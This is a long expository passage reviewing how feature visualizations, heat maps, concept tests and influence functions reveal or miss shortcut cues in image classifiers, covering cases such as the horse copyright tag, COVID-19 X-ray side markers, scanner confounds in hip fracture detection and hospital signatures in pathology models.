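Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. They studied features in six vision transformers rather than single units. A feature is a pattern of activity across many units that tends to stand for one thing. Participants saw a visualization made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words.

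Participants' clicks scored an average of 86 for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Scores were lower for four newer models of about the same size, at about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3 and about 71 for SigLIP and DINOv2. Participants felt most confident describing DINOv2's features, although their clicks scored lowest for that model and their descriptions agreed least.

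These scores look better than those in the covering experiment, but they do not show that visualizations have improved. Participants saw all three kinds of explanation together, so the visualization may have contributed little. The researchers also judged each click against a heat map, which only estimates where the feature is active. A second heat-map method gave broadly the same ranking of the models.

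The strongest predictor of success was how concentrated a feature's activity was. Models whose features were active in smaller areas had higher clicking scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across only six models. If the pattern holds more widely, people will find it hardest to recognise features that respond to properties of the whole picture, such as its blur or balance of frequencies. Several shortcut cues are of this kind.

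### Replacing the participants with a program

Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) therefore simulates the participant. For each of the two new photographs, its program calculates

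match(x) = the highest similarity between x and any of the nine reference pictures

and presumably a person would also favour the photograph with the better match. The references are photographs, because people had done consistently worse with visualizations. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed an automatic score for individual units that correlates well with the results from people.

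Such scores let researchers examine whole networks, but they measure how predictable a unit seems, not whether anyone has identified the right cue. The "cow" unit described earlier, for example, responds only to grass. If the photographs that activate it most all show cows on grass, a program can match one cow to another and give the unit a high score. Researchers would then see an easily understood cow detector and miss the shortcut.

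### Visualizations as a source of hypotheses

A defender of visualizations could object that these experiments all test the wrong use of them. A computer can calculate exactly how a unit will respond to a photograph, so nobody needs to guess, but investigators do need ideas about which photographs to try. A visualization that leads them to test for an arm next to a dumbbell is useful even if the strength of the effect remains unknown, and a method that produces many false leads can still be worthwhile if each one is easy to check. Olah and colleagues themselves wrote in 2017 that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

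The experiments leave this defence largely untested. Participants chose between pictures that someone else had prepared, and those who described features in words did not have to find out whether a network relied on those features. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a more relevant measure called debugging utility, which is the probability that people fix a model's error with the explanation minus the probability that they fix it without one. None of the prediction studies measured this.

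Researchers can also form hypotheses from photographs, which need no optimisation. To justify the extra work, visualizations would have to suggest cues that photographs do not, or show more clearly which part of a photograph matters. The covering experiment tested for the second advantage and found none on average. Visualizations may still have this advantage for some units, but, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, there is currently no way to know in advance which ones.

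A visualization with no recognisable content can mean that the visualization failed, so it is not evidence that a unit or feature responds to no cue. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the method to features inside a diffusion model. One feature was most often active at three stages of generation. At two of them, its visualizations clearly showed a human figure, as did the dataset examples that activated it. At the third, they were plain images with nothing recognisable in them, although the feature was active there too.

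## The horse photographer's tag and the hospital scanner: shortcuts found with heat maps

The arm in the dumbbell visualizations remains an unconfirmed shortcut cue. Heat maps have a stronger record, having led researchers to shortcuts that nobody had deliberately planted in the classifiers. In several cases, the researchers then confirmed the cue by editing images.

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches by the directions of their edges, summarises the patches in several areas of the picture, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The two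 found horses almost equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's often highlighted the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from one horse-themed website and had a small copyright tag there. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tag.

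When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. Removing the tag is the test of reliance. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier answered "horse", which shows that the tag can override a car. Across the test photographs as a whole, the older classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with a tag than in those without one. Easier photographs are unlikely to be the explanation, because they should have helped the network too, and its performance was largely unaffected.

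Four out of five horse photographs lack the tag, so it cannot fully explain how the older classifier recognized horses. In many of the untagged photographs, that classifier's heat maps highlighted the hurdles at show-jumping events. The network also did better on pictures with hurdles, which might suggest that it used them too, but its heat maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees, and the researchers concluded that it ignored the hurdles. This argument is weaker than the one about the tag because it assumes that the heat maps are accurate, though painting out the hurdles would test it.

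### Dividing a score among the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues made these heat maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the classifier's score for a class and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until every pixel has a share. Suppose unit j has a share R(j), and unit i in the layer below contributed z(i, j) to its activation. Unit i then receives

R(i) = Σ R(j) · z(i, j) / Z(j)

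where the sum runs over all the units j that i feeds into, and Z(j) is the total of all contributions to j. If a unit has a share of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. Nothing is lost on the way, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score. In practice, researchers use modified rules that keep the division stable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

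The simplest heat maps show how the score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Relevance propagation divides the classifier's score among the pixels, but a pixel's share does not measure how much the classifier relies on it either. For example, if a horse and a tag each contribute 1 to a unit whose output cannot exceed 1, each receives half of the relevance, yet removing either one leaves the output at 1. Only the edited photographs could show that the older classifier needed the tag.

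### Sorting heat maps into groups

The researchers first noticed the tag by looking at individual heat maps. Since nobody can do this for a whole collection, they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps automatically:

1. A program computes a heat map for every test photograph of one class and shrinks it to a grid of 20 × 20 values.
2. It links each map to the few maps most similar to it.
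3. It estimates how many separate groups the links form.
4. A person looks at examples from each group.

The third step uses a matrix W, in which W(i, j) is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 if they are not. In its basic form, the program computes

L = D − W

where D is a diagonal matrix listing how many links each map has. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. In real data the groups are usually still loosely connected, so the program looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

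SpRAy found four groups in the older classifier's heat maps for horses, without being given any information about the tag. One group highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because its position on the square grid depends on the photograph's proportions. The same analysis found only one connected group in the photographs themselves, so the heat maps added information that separated the groups.

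Recovering a cue the researchers already knew about is a modest success. More impressively, SpRAy also exposed one they had missed when they inspected the network's heat maps for all 20 classes. Some of the aeroplane maps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network takes square input, so the researchers had extended each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane in the sky, this adds plain blue strips.

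The researchers tested the plain strips at the edges of aeroplane photographs more thoroughly than the tag. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most, and cropping the photographs to a square also lowered it. Cropping is the fairer test because noise adds evidence against an aeroplane as well as removing the strips, although cropping also enlarges the aeroplane. Adding strips of a suitable plain colour to pictures without aeroplanes raised the aeroplane score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides, as the heat maps had suggested. The network relied on the strips, but the researchers do not think the strips were its main evidence.

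Lapuschkin and colleagues call such behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. According to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small changes in its handler's posture and expression.

### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

A heat map raised the suspicion of a shortcut in the horse classifier, but programs that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays were suspect before anyone made a heat map. Many research groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

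DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation. Their 408 positive X-rays came from a public repository of images collected from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard network that several of the published detectors had used. DeGrave told Physics World that research groups usually publish instructions rather than trained models, and that those instructions can produce a range of models. The results therefore concern a way of building detectors rather than a particular product.

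The networks performed well on new X-rays from the original sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on images from the original ones, although the positive and negative Spanish X-rays came from the same region.

A network's performance can drop at outside hospitals for reasons other than shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues considered two. The first was the size of the network, but simpler models generalised no better. The second was that the positive images from publications might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, which were labelled from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

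They then used heat maps to look for specific cues. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an X-ray x with many COVID-negative X-rays x′ from the training data. Pixel i receives the average of

[x(i) − x′(i)] · ∂f/∂x(i)

where f is the network's output and the sensitivity ∂f/∂x(i) comes from a randomly chosen blend of the two images. A pixel therefore scores highly if it differs from the same pixel in typical negative images and the network is sensitive to the difference.

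Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm. The side markers differed in style between the two sources. The shoulders also appeared higher in the positive images, so the highlighted edges might reflect how patients were positioned.

The researchers also generated counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray might look if it belonged to the other class. They trained one network to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse. Converting an image to the other class and back had to reproduce the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The generated images had altered side markers and borders, but the lungs also became more or less opaque, as they would with genuine disease.

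These changes show which cues are available in the data, because the generating networks were trained on the X-rays, not on the COVID-19 detector. When DeGrave and colleagues gave the altered images to the detector, its prediction reliably changed, so the changes included cues that it used. But the images had changed in several ways at once, and the detector might have been responding to the lungs.

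The decisive step was to change one thing at a time. The researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19. If p is the probability that the network gives, then

log odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

For comparison, they made 1,000 random swaps of patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
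|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about a million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

The random edits make it unlikely that disturbing the image caused these changes. But each swap also adds an opposing cue, as Wang and Lu's background change did. Deleting the markers from many X-rays would give a better estimate of how much the network normally relies on them.

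DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared at outside hospitals and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that also work there. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either could accompany the diagnosis at both the original and outside hospitals. A good result at an outside hospital therefore cannot rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues' conclusion is plausible, but these results do not show how much the COVID-19 networks used such cues.

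Researchers have also found cues in COVID-19 data without heat maps. Müller and colleagues used a network that compresses images into a few numbers, and found that one of the numbers most closely related to the diagnosis encoded the patient's position. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections with classifiers that respond to only one property, such as sharpness or contrast. Both properties distinguished positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three assembled by medical professionals. These methods examine the data, so they show that a cue is available but not whether a given detector relies on it.

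### Hip fractures and the scanner

Sharpness, contrast and the traces that a scanner leaves are features of the whole image. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied such cues in 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, about 3% of which showed a fracture.

The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The fracture classifier scored 0.78. But similar classifiers also predicted all 19 other variables they tried, including the scanner model (1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority (0.79). Most of these variables were related to fractures, so the fracture classifier could have been using those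 variables.

Erasing every trace of a scanner from an image is difficult, so the researchers changed the test set. They paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one without a fracture from a similar patient, and then with one from both a similar patient and similar hospital circumstances. A variable that is the same in both groups can't help a classifier tell them apart.

| How the X-rays without fractures were matched | AUC |
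|---|---|
| Not matched (chosen at random) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the classifier did no better than chance. Matching might simply make the task harder, since patients with similar symptoms may have similar-looking hips. To check, Badgeley and colleagues applied the procedure to another team's fracture detector, trained on Australian X-rays, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because there were fewer variables to match.

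Matching can show that a model relies on a group of cues without showing which of them matters. Adebayo and colleagues cite this study as an example of a model relying on the type of scanner, but the AUC had already fallen when the researchers matched patients' symptoms. Matching the symptoms also happened to even out the fracture rates on the two most common scanners, so the results do not separate the influence of symptoms from that of the scanner.

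The design of the classifier may have encouraged the shortcut. The researchers used an existing network, trained on everyday photographs, to convert each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, then reduced these to ten before training the final classifier. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. The ten numbers may therefore have preserved traces of the scanner while losing the fine line of a fracture. The Australian detector, by contrast, first located the hip joint and then examined it at much higher resolution.

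This discovery did not involve a heat map, and one might have been misleading. A scanner can affect the brightness and grain of the hip as much as the rest of the image, so a map could highlight the hip joint even if the classifier relied on the scanner.

### Shortcuts learned without labels

In all these cases, the training labels linked a cue to a class. Many current systems instead start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned, often without class labels, to represent images as lists of numbers. Developers then train small classifiers on these lists, so a shortcut in the foundation model can spread to many classifiers.

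In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with captions. They used its representations to train a COVID-19 classifier on data similar to DeGrave's. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It correctly classified every test image from the American hospital but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative images from the public repository. There were only 25 negative images from the repository, so the percentage is imprecise.

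To find the cause, the researchers used BiLRP, an existing method that extends relevance propagation from single images to pairs. A foundation model treats two images as similar if their lists of numbers, Φ(x) and Φ(x′), have a large product:

similarity = Σ Φ(k, x) · Φ(k, x′)

where k runs over the entries in the lists. BiLRP divides this total among pairs of places, one in each image. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, much of the similarity came from written annotations that appeared in both. This explains why the classifier might struggle with negative images from the same repository, though the errors alone do not prove that the text caused them.

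The researchers then ran a firmer test with general-purpose models and photographs of eight kinds of truck. BiLRP indicated that CLIP, which also learns from captions, used a logo in the corner of garbage-truck pictures. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered versions of the same picture, it highlighted the truck itself. The researchers added the logo to every test picture, so that it no longer distinguished garbage trucks from the others:

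| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with a logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without its most text-responsive channels | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The heat maps were right about the models that did not use the logo as well as the one that did, which is stronger evidence for them than a single confirmed discovery. Switching off a few text-responsive channels in an early layer also removed nearly all of the harm, which supports the explanation that CLIP was responding to the text. However, the evidence covers only one logo and a handful of models.

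Kauffmann and colleagues also found a frequency cue in a simple program that detects manufacturing defects by measuring how far a product photograph is from photographs of flawless products. Its pixel heat maps mostly highlighted the defects but also some of the background. To find out why, the researchers rewrote each image as a sum of waves and divided the score among the frequencies as well as the pixels. Most of the background's share of the score came from high frequencies, which carry fine detail.

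The interpretation implied that the program would do worse if fine detail disappeared, even if the images became cleaner. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out spurious detail, the share of defective products that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. When they blurred the images before giving them to the program, its F1 score was 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one. A heat map can therefore help to find a cue that has no particular location in the image, provided the map has an axis for frequency.

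### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology foundation models convert microscope images of tissue into numerical representations. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a signature across the whole image. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten public models and found that all strongly encoded which hospital an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises the study, the hospital could be predicted with 93 to 99% accuracy from the representations of all but one model.

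The study also measured whether this information dominates, using a robustness index based on which images lie close together in a model's representation. A value above 1 means that images group more by biology, such as the type of cancer, than by hospital. Only one model exceeded 1, and only slightly. The best evidence that the signature affects diagnoses is that when classifiers built on these models made errors, they tended to confuse an image with images of other classes from the same hospital.

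*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a later analysis of 20 models, whose robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, apparently on a scale where 1 is full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Standardising the stain colours and correcting the representations, even together, did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used a different measure and ranked 20 models similarly on three benchmarks, so the differences between models do not seem specific to one collection.

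Further training can weaken the signature. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrained ten models and evaluated them on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reported that such training raised the robustness index of every model it tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, bringing many of them close to 0.9. The models' ability to group images by class changed comparatively little. A higher index means the hospital affects the representation less overall. But a diagnostic classifier could still use what remains of the signature if the signature predicts the label in its training data, so each classifier needs its own test.

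### The missing denominator

These discoveries show that heat maps can lead people to real shortcuts, but not how often they do. Teams can publish the shortcuts they find, but a team that sees nothing odd in its heat maps and releases a flawed classifier may never learn of its mistake. We can't calculate a success rate from published cases without knowing how many attempts there were.

In a few documented cases, heat maps did not make a shortcut easy to notice. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heat maps that showed the aeroplane strips, but they noticed the strips only after clustering. Müller and colleagues made heat maps for a set of celebrity portraits in which gender was a shortcut cue. The maps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, which seem like sensible places to examine in a face, and did not make the role of gender obvious.

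The known successes of heat maps also mostly involve tags, logos and side markers, which are small, stay in roughly the same position and look out of place once highlighted. Researchers found the hip-fracture shortcut and the hospital signatures by other means. The published cases therefore probably overstate how well ordinary heat maps would reveal shortcuts in general.

False alarms are even harder to count. In the COVID-19 study, the maps also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues attribute this to differences in positioning, but the edits they describe tested only the markers and shoulders. Researchers also usually have little reason to publish the finding that a highlighted region doesn't matter.

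Adebayo and colleagues point out that the well-known discoveries of shortcuts conflict with studies in which practitioners struggled to find spurious cues using explanations. These findings can both be true if the well-known discoveries are a selection of cases where the tools worked well. Researchers need planted cues to estimate how often a tool misses a real shortcut or reports a false one.

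## Planted tags, stripes and blur: testing tools when the answer is known

Adebayo and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with planted cues in 2022. They trained some image classifiers that relied on a cue they had added and others that did not, then compared what three kinds of tool showed about each.

The planted cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue marked one class in the training images. In the main task, networks trained on 12,282 X-rays of children's hands learned to recognise five stages of growth, and the cue appeared on images in the pre-puberty class. The other tasks were grading arthritis in knee X-rays and naming ten breeds of dog.

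Planting a cue makes it available, but a network may still ignore it. The researchers therefore calculated a spurious score for each model:

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class when the cue goes in / images without the cue that the model had put in another class

A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

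The score measures cue preference, because it tests whether the classifier follows the cue or the rest of the image when the two conflict. Classifiers with scores in a wide middle range count as neither faulty nor normal. The skin-cancer classifier would fall in that range, with a score of about 0.78, because pasted patches switched about 78% of its correct "malignant" answers. The experiment therefore tests tools on very strong shortcuts, and a tool that does well on them might still miss a shortcut of more ordinary strength.

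### What each tool calculates

Adebayo and colleagues tested four heat-map methods. The simplest shows the size of the gradient, |∂z/∂x(i)|, which is how fast the class score z changes with the brightness of pixel i. These maps tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages the gradients from 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added.

Integrated gradients addresses a different problem. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness until the pixel is half bright and then levels off. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although the pixel contributed to the score. The method therefore fades the image in from a baseline b, here a black picture, and adds up the gradients on the way:

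IG(i) = [x(i) − b(i)] · ∫ ∂z/∂x(i) dα, with the gradient taken at b + α(x − b) and α running from 0 to 1

Guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation by also discarding negative gradients at every ReLU, a function that zeroes negative numbers. The resulting maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps.

A concept test called TCAV starts with a person who chooses a concept, such as the hospital tag, and collects images that contain it. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's activity on those images from its activity on others. The weights of that classifier form a concept activation vector v, which gives the direction of the concept in a layer's activity h. For each image of a class, the tool calculates

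sensitivity = ∇z(h) · v

A positive value means that shifting the activity towards the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive value. For the hand X-rays, the researchers tested the planted cues alongside six parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine.

Influence functions look for training images that affected an answer. They estimate how the loss L on a test image t would change if training image i counted slightly more during training:

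influence(t, i) = −∇L(t) · H⁻¹∇L(i)

The gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers calculated them for linear models they had trained to imitate the networks. If the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray all have tags, a user might suspect that the tag matters.

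### The tag in a model that ignores it

Adebayo and colleagues used three measures to evaluate the heat maps. Each compares two maps by their structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. The researchers call 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high.

- **Known cue:** how closely the faulty model's map of an image with the cue resembles an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
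- **Unknown cue:** how closely the faulty and normal models' maps resemble each other for an image without the cue. A high score is bad, because the faulty model's map would look normal.
- **False alarm:** how closely the two models' maps resemble each other for an image with the cue. A high score is bad here too. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for the faulty one.

The table gives the similarity to the ideal tag-only map for both kinds of model.

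| Method | Hand X-rays: faulty model | Hand X-rays: normal model | Dog breeds: faulty model | Dog breeds: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods do fairly well on the faulty models, but on the dog photographs, maps of normal models scored almost as high, at 0.73 to 0.81. With plain gradients, the normal model scored higher than the faulty one. A highlighted tag in one of these maps is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on it. The difference between normal and faulty models was clearer on the hand X-rays, especially with integrated gradients.

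### Maps that barely change with the model

Guided backpropagation scored highest for both detection and false alarms. An older experiment suggests this is because it mostly traces edges, so it will mark a tag in any model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should when a network loses what it has learned, but guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network.

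Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels integrated gradients marked as counting for and against the class. But the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible in the map, so a person could easily have thought the map was sensible.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that most of the test images contained a single central object. Even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, and a correct map of the trained network would mark it too, so the two maps could look alike even if the method depends on the model. They combined pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of the two determine the label. Guided backpropagation marked only the relevant picture for the network trained on this task, but marked both for an untrained network. The method therefore depends on the model to some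 extent. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that checks of this kind are too weak to show which heat-map method is better.

### Searching for an unknown cue

Some of the same researchers published tests in 2020 in which heat maps did identify planted backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues point out that those tests assumed the user already knew what to look for. They designed their 2022 measure for unknown cues to remove that assumption.

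With the tag, guided backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75 on this measure, so its maps of faulty and normal models looked much alike. The other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42. The researchers conclude that none of the four reveals an unknown tag, but by their own scale the similarity for those three is weak, so the maps did differ. That difference may not help a user, who normally has one model and no normal version to compare it with. Separately trained networks may also give different maps even when neither is faulty, so the similarity between two normal models would be a useful baseline.

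I find the choice of images more troubling.

The measure uses only images without the cue, but a user who does not know about the tag may still have tagged X-rays. Test images often come from the same source as the training images and so contain the same cues. Nobody suspected the copyright tag in the horse photographs, but heat maps could reveal it because a fifth of the photographs had it. The measure fits a narrower situation, such as a hospital that buys a classifier and tests it on its own untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a user might also discover a cue by inspecting images that contain it. False alarms would still be a problem, since the maps can also mark the tag when the model is normal.

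The heat maps revealed blur poorly even when the cue was known, with a similarity to the ideal map of only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. Blur is a realistic cue, since blurred backgrounds also indicated animals in the Corel photographs. However, another table in the appendix, apparently of the same quantity, gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on the hand X-rays. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, so the exact values for blur deserve less weight than those for the tag.

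TCAV distinguished faulty models from normal ones when the tag or the stripes were among the concepts tested, without wrongly flagging the normal ones, but it failed on blur. When the concepts tested were only parts of the hand, the scores did not reveal the fault, so someone has to think of the cue first. A related method finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

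Influence functions also needed the right test image. For a test image with the cue, more of the top-ranked training images had the cue when the model was faulty than when it was not. But the share of top-ranked images from the correct class also rose, which a user could easily mistake for a sign of a good model.

### Two hundred users

The researchers also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants were warned about possible spurious cues. They saw the output of SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

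| Tool | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. It may have helped because it lists concepts by name, which leaves less to interpret.

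"Ineffective" is a slightly harsh summary of these ratings. Even without a warning, people who used SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. These two tools made people doubt the faulty model more, but not enough to reject it. Influence functions did not help people tell the models apart. A one-point difference may not mean much, though, because medians on a five-point scale are coarse and warned participants without a tool preferred the faulty model.

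Other studies have found that explanations do lower trust in a flawed model. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with a classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves that relied on snow instead. The explanations came from LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's predictions on altered copies of an image. Significantly fewer people trusted the classifier after seeing an explanation that highlighted its bias. That explanation clearly showed the cue, so the result doesn't conflict with the failures above.

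In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people who understood an explanation better also perceived more bias in biased models and trusted them less. But changing the display's design could restore some of that trust without making the model fairer. Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation gives people an accurate picture of the model.

### Information that people cannot see

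Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the three measures are hard to interpret and cannot compare different kinds of tool. They demonstrated this with artificial heat maps. Ideal maps, which marked the cue whenever the model relied on it, scored 1.000 for detecting a known cue, but maps of pure noise scored 0.965. Structural similarity can evidently be high for a map that contains no information, depending on how the maps are scaled.

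Their alternative replaces the human user with a program. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models for each cue, then used explanations from 70 of each to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining models; guessing would score 50%.

The idea comes from information theory. If the two groups are equally common, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

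lowest loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' explanations. D is 0 if the explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers don't get close enough to this limit for their loss to be a good estimate of D, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy.

The tests used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. The cues were a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image.

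| Cue | Heat maps: flat / 3D | Influential training images: flat / 3D | Extracted concepts: flat / 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% / 100% | 89% / 68% | 72% / 60% |
| Stripe | 83% / 100% | 88% / 87% | 71% / 72% |
| Noise | 72% / 99% | 80% / 70% | 74% / 57% |

All the tools did better than chance, and heat maps of the three-dimensional shapes revealed the faulty models almost every time. This held even for images that lacked the cue and came from a class unrelated to it, in which people could see nothing suspicious.

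That last result also suggests that the classifier was relying on something other than the cue. For such images, it scored 49% with the ideal heat maps, which gave it no information, but at least 98% with the real ones. It must have recognised some other trace that the two kinds of training leave in a network. Such a trace could be useful, but the classifier learned it from 140 models whose faults the researchers already knew. Someone with a single suspect model and no idea of the cue has no such collection. The experiment shows that explanations contain information about shortcuts, but not that they help anyone find one.

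### Chest X-rays that keep the cue

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested tools on images that contained the cue. They trained networks to diagnose an enlarged heart from chest X-rays, adding a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0 and 100% of the positive training images and the same share of positive test images. Accuracy rose with the share, so networks that used the shortcut would have scored better on an ordinary test.

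They measured

confounder sensitivity = cue pixels among the top 10% of the heat map / all cue pixels

and also checked whether a map changed when the cue did. They used only images for which adding or removing the cue reversed the diagnosis.

Of the methods that work on any network, SHAP performed best. It estimates how much adding each part of an image changes the model's score, averaged over the possible orders of adding the parts. SHAP was excellent at finding tags but poor at finding the bright lines, probably because it divides the image into patches and a small tag fits inside one. Attri-Net, a classifier that builds its heat maps first and bases its diagnosis on them, had the most balanced results. Guided backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the training images contained the cue.

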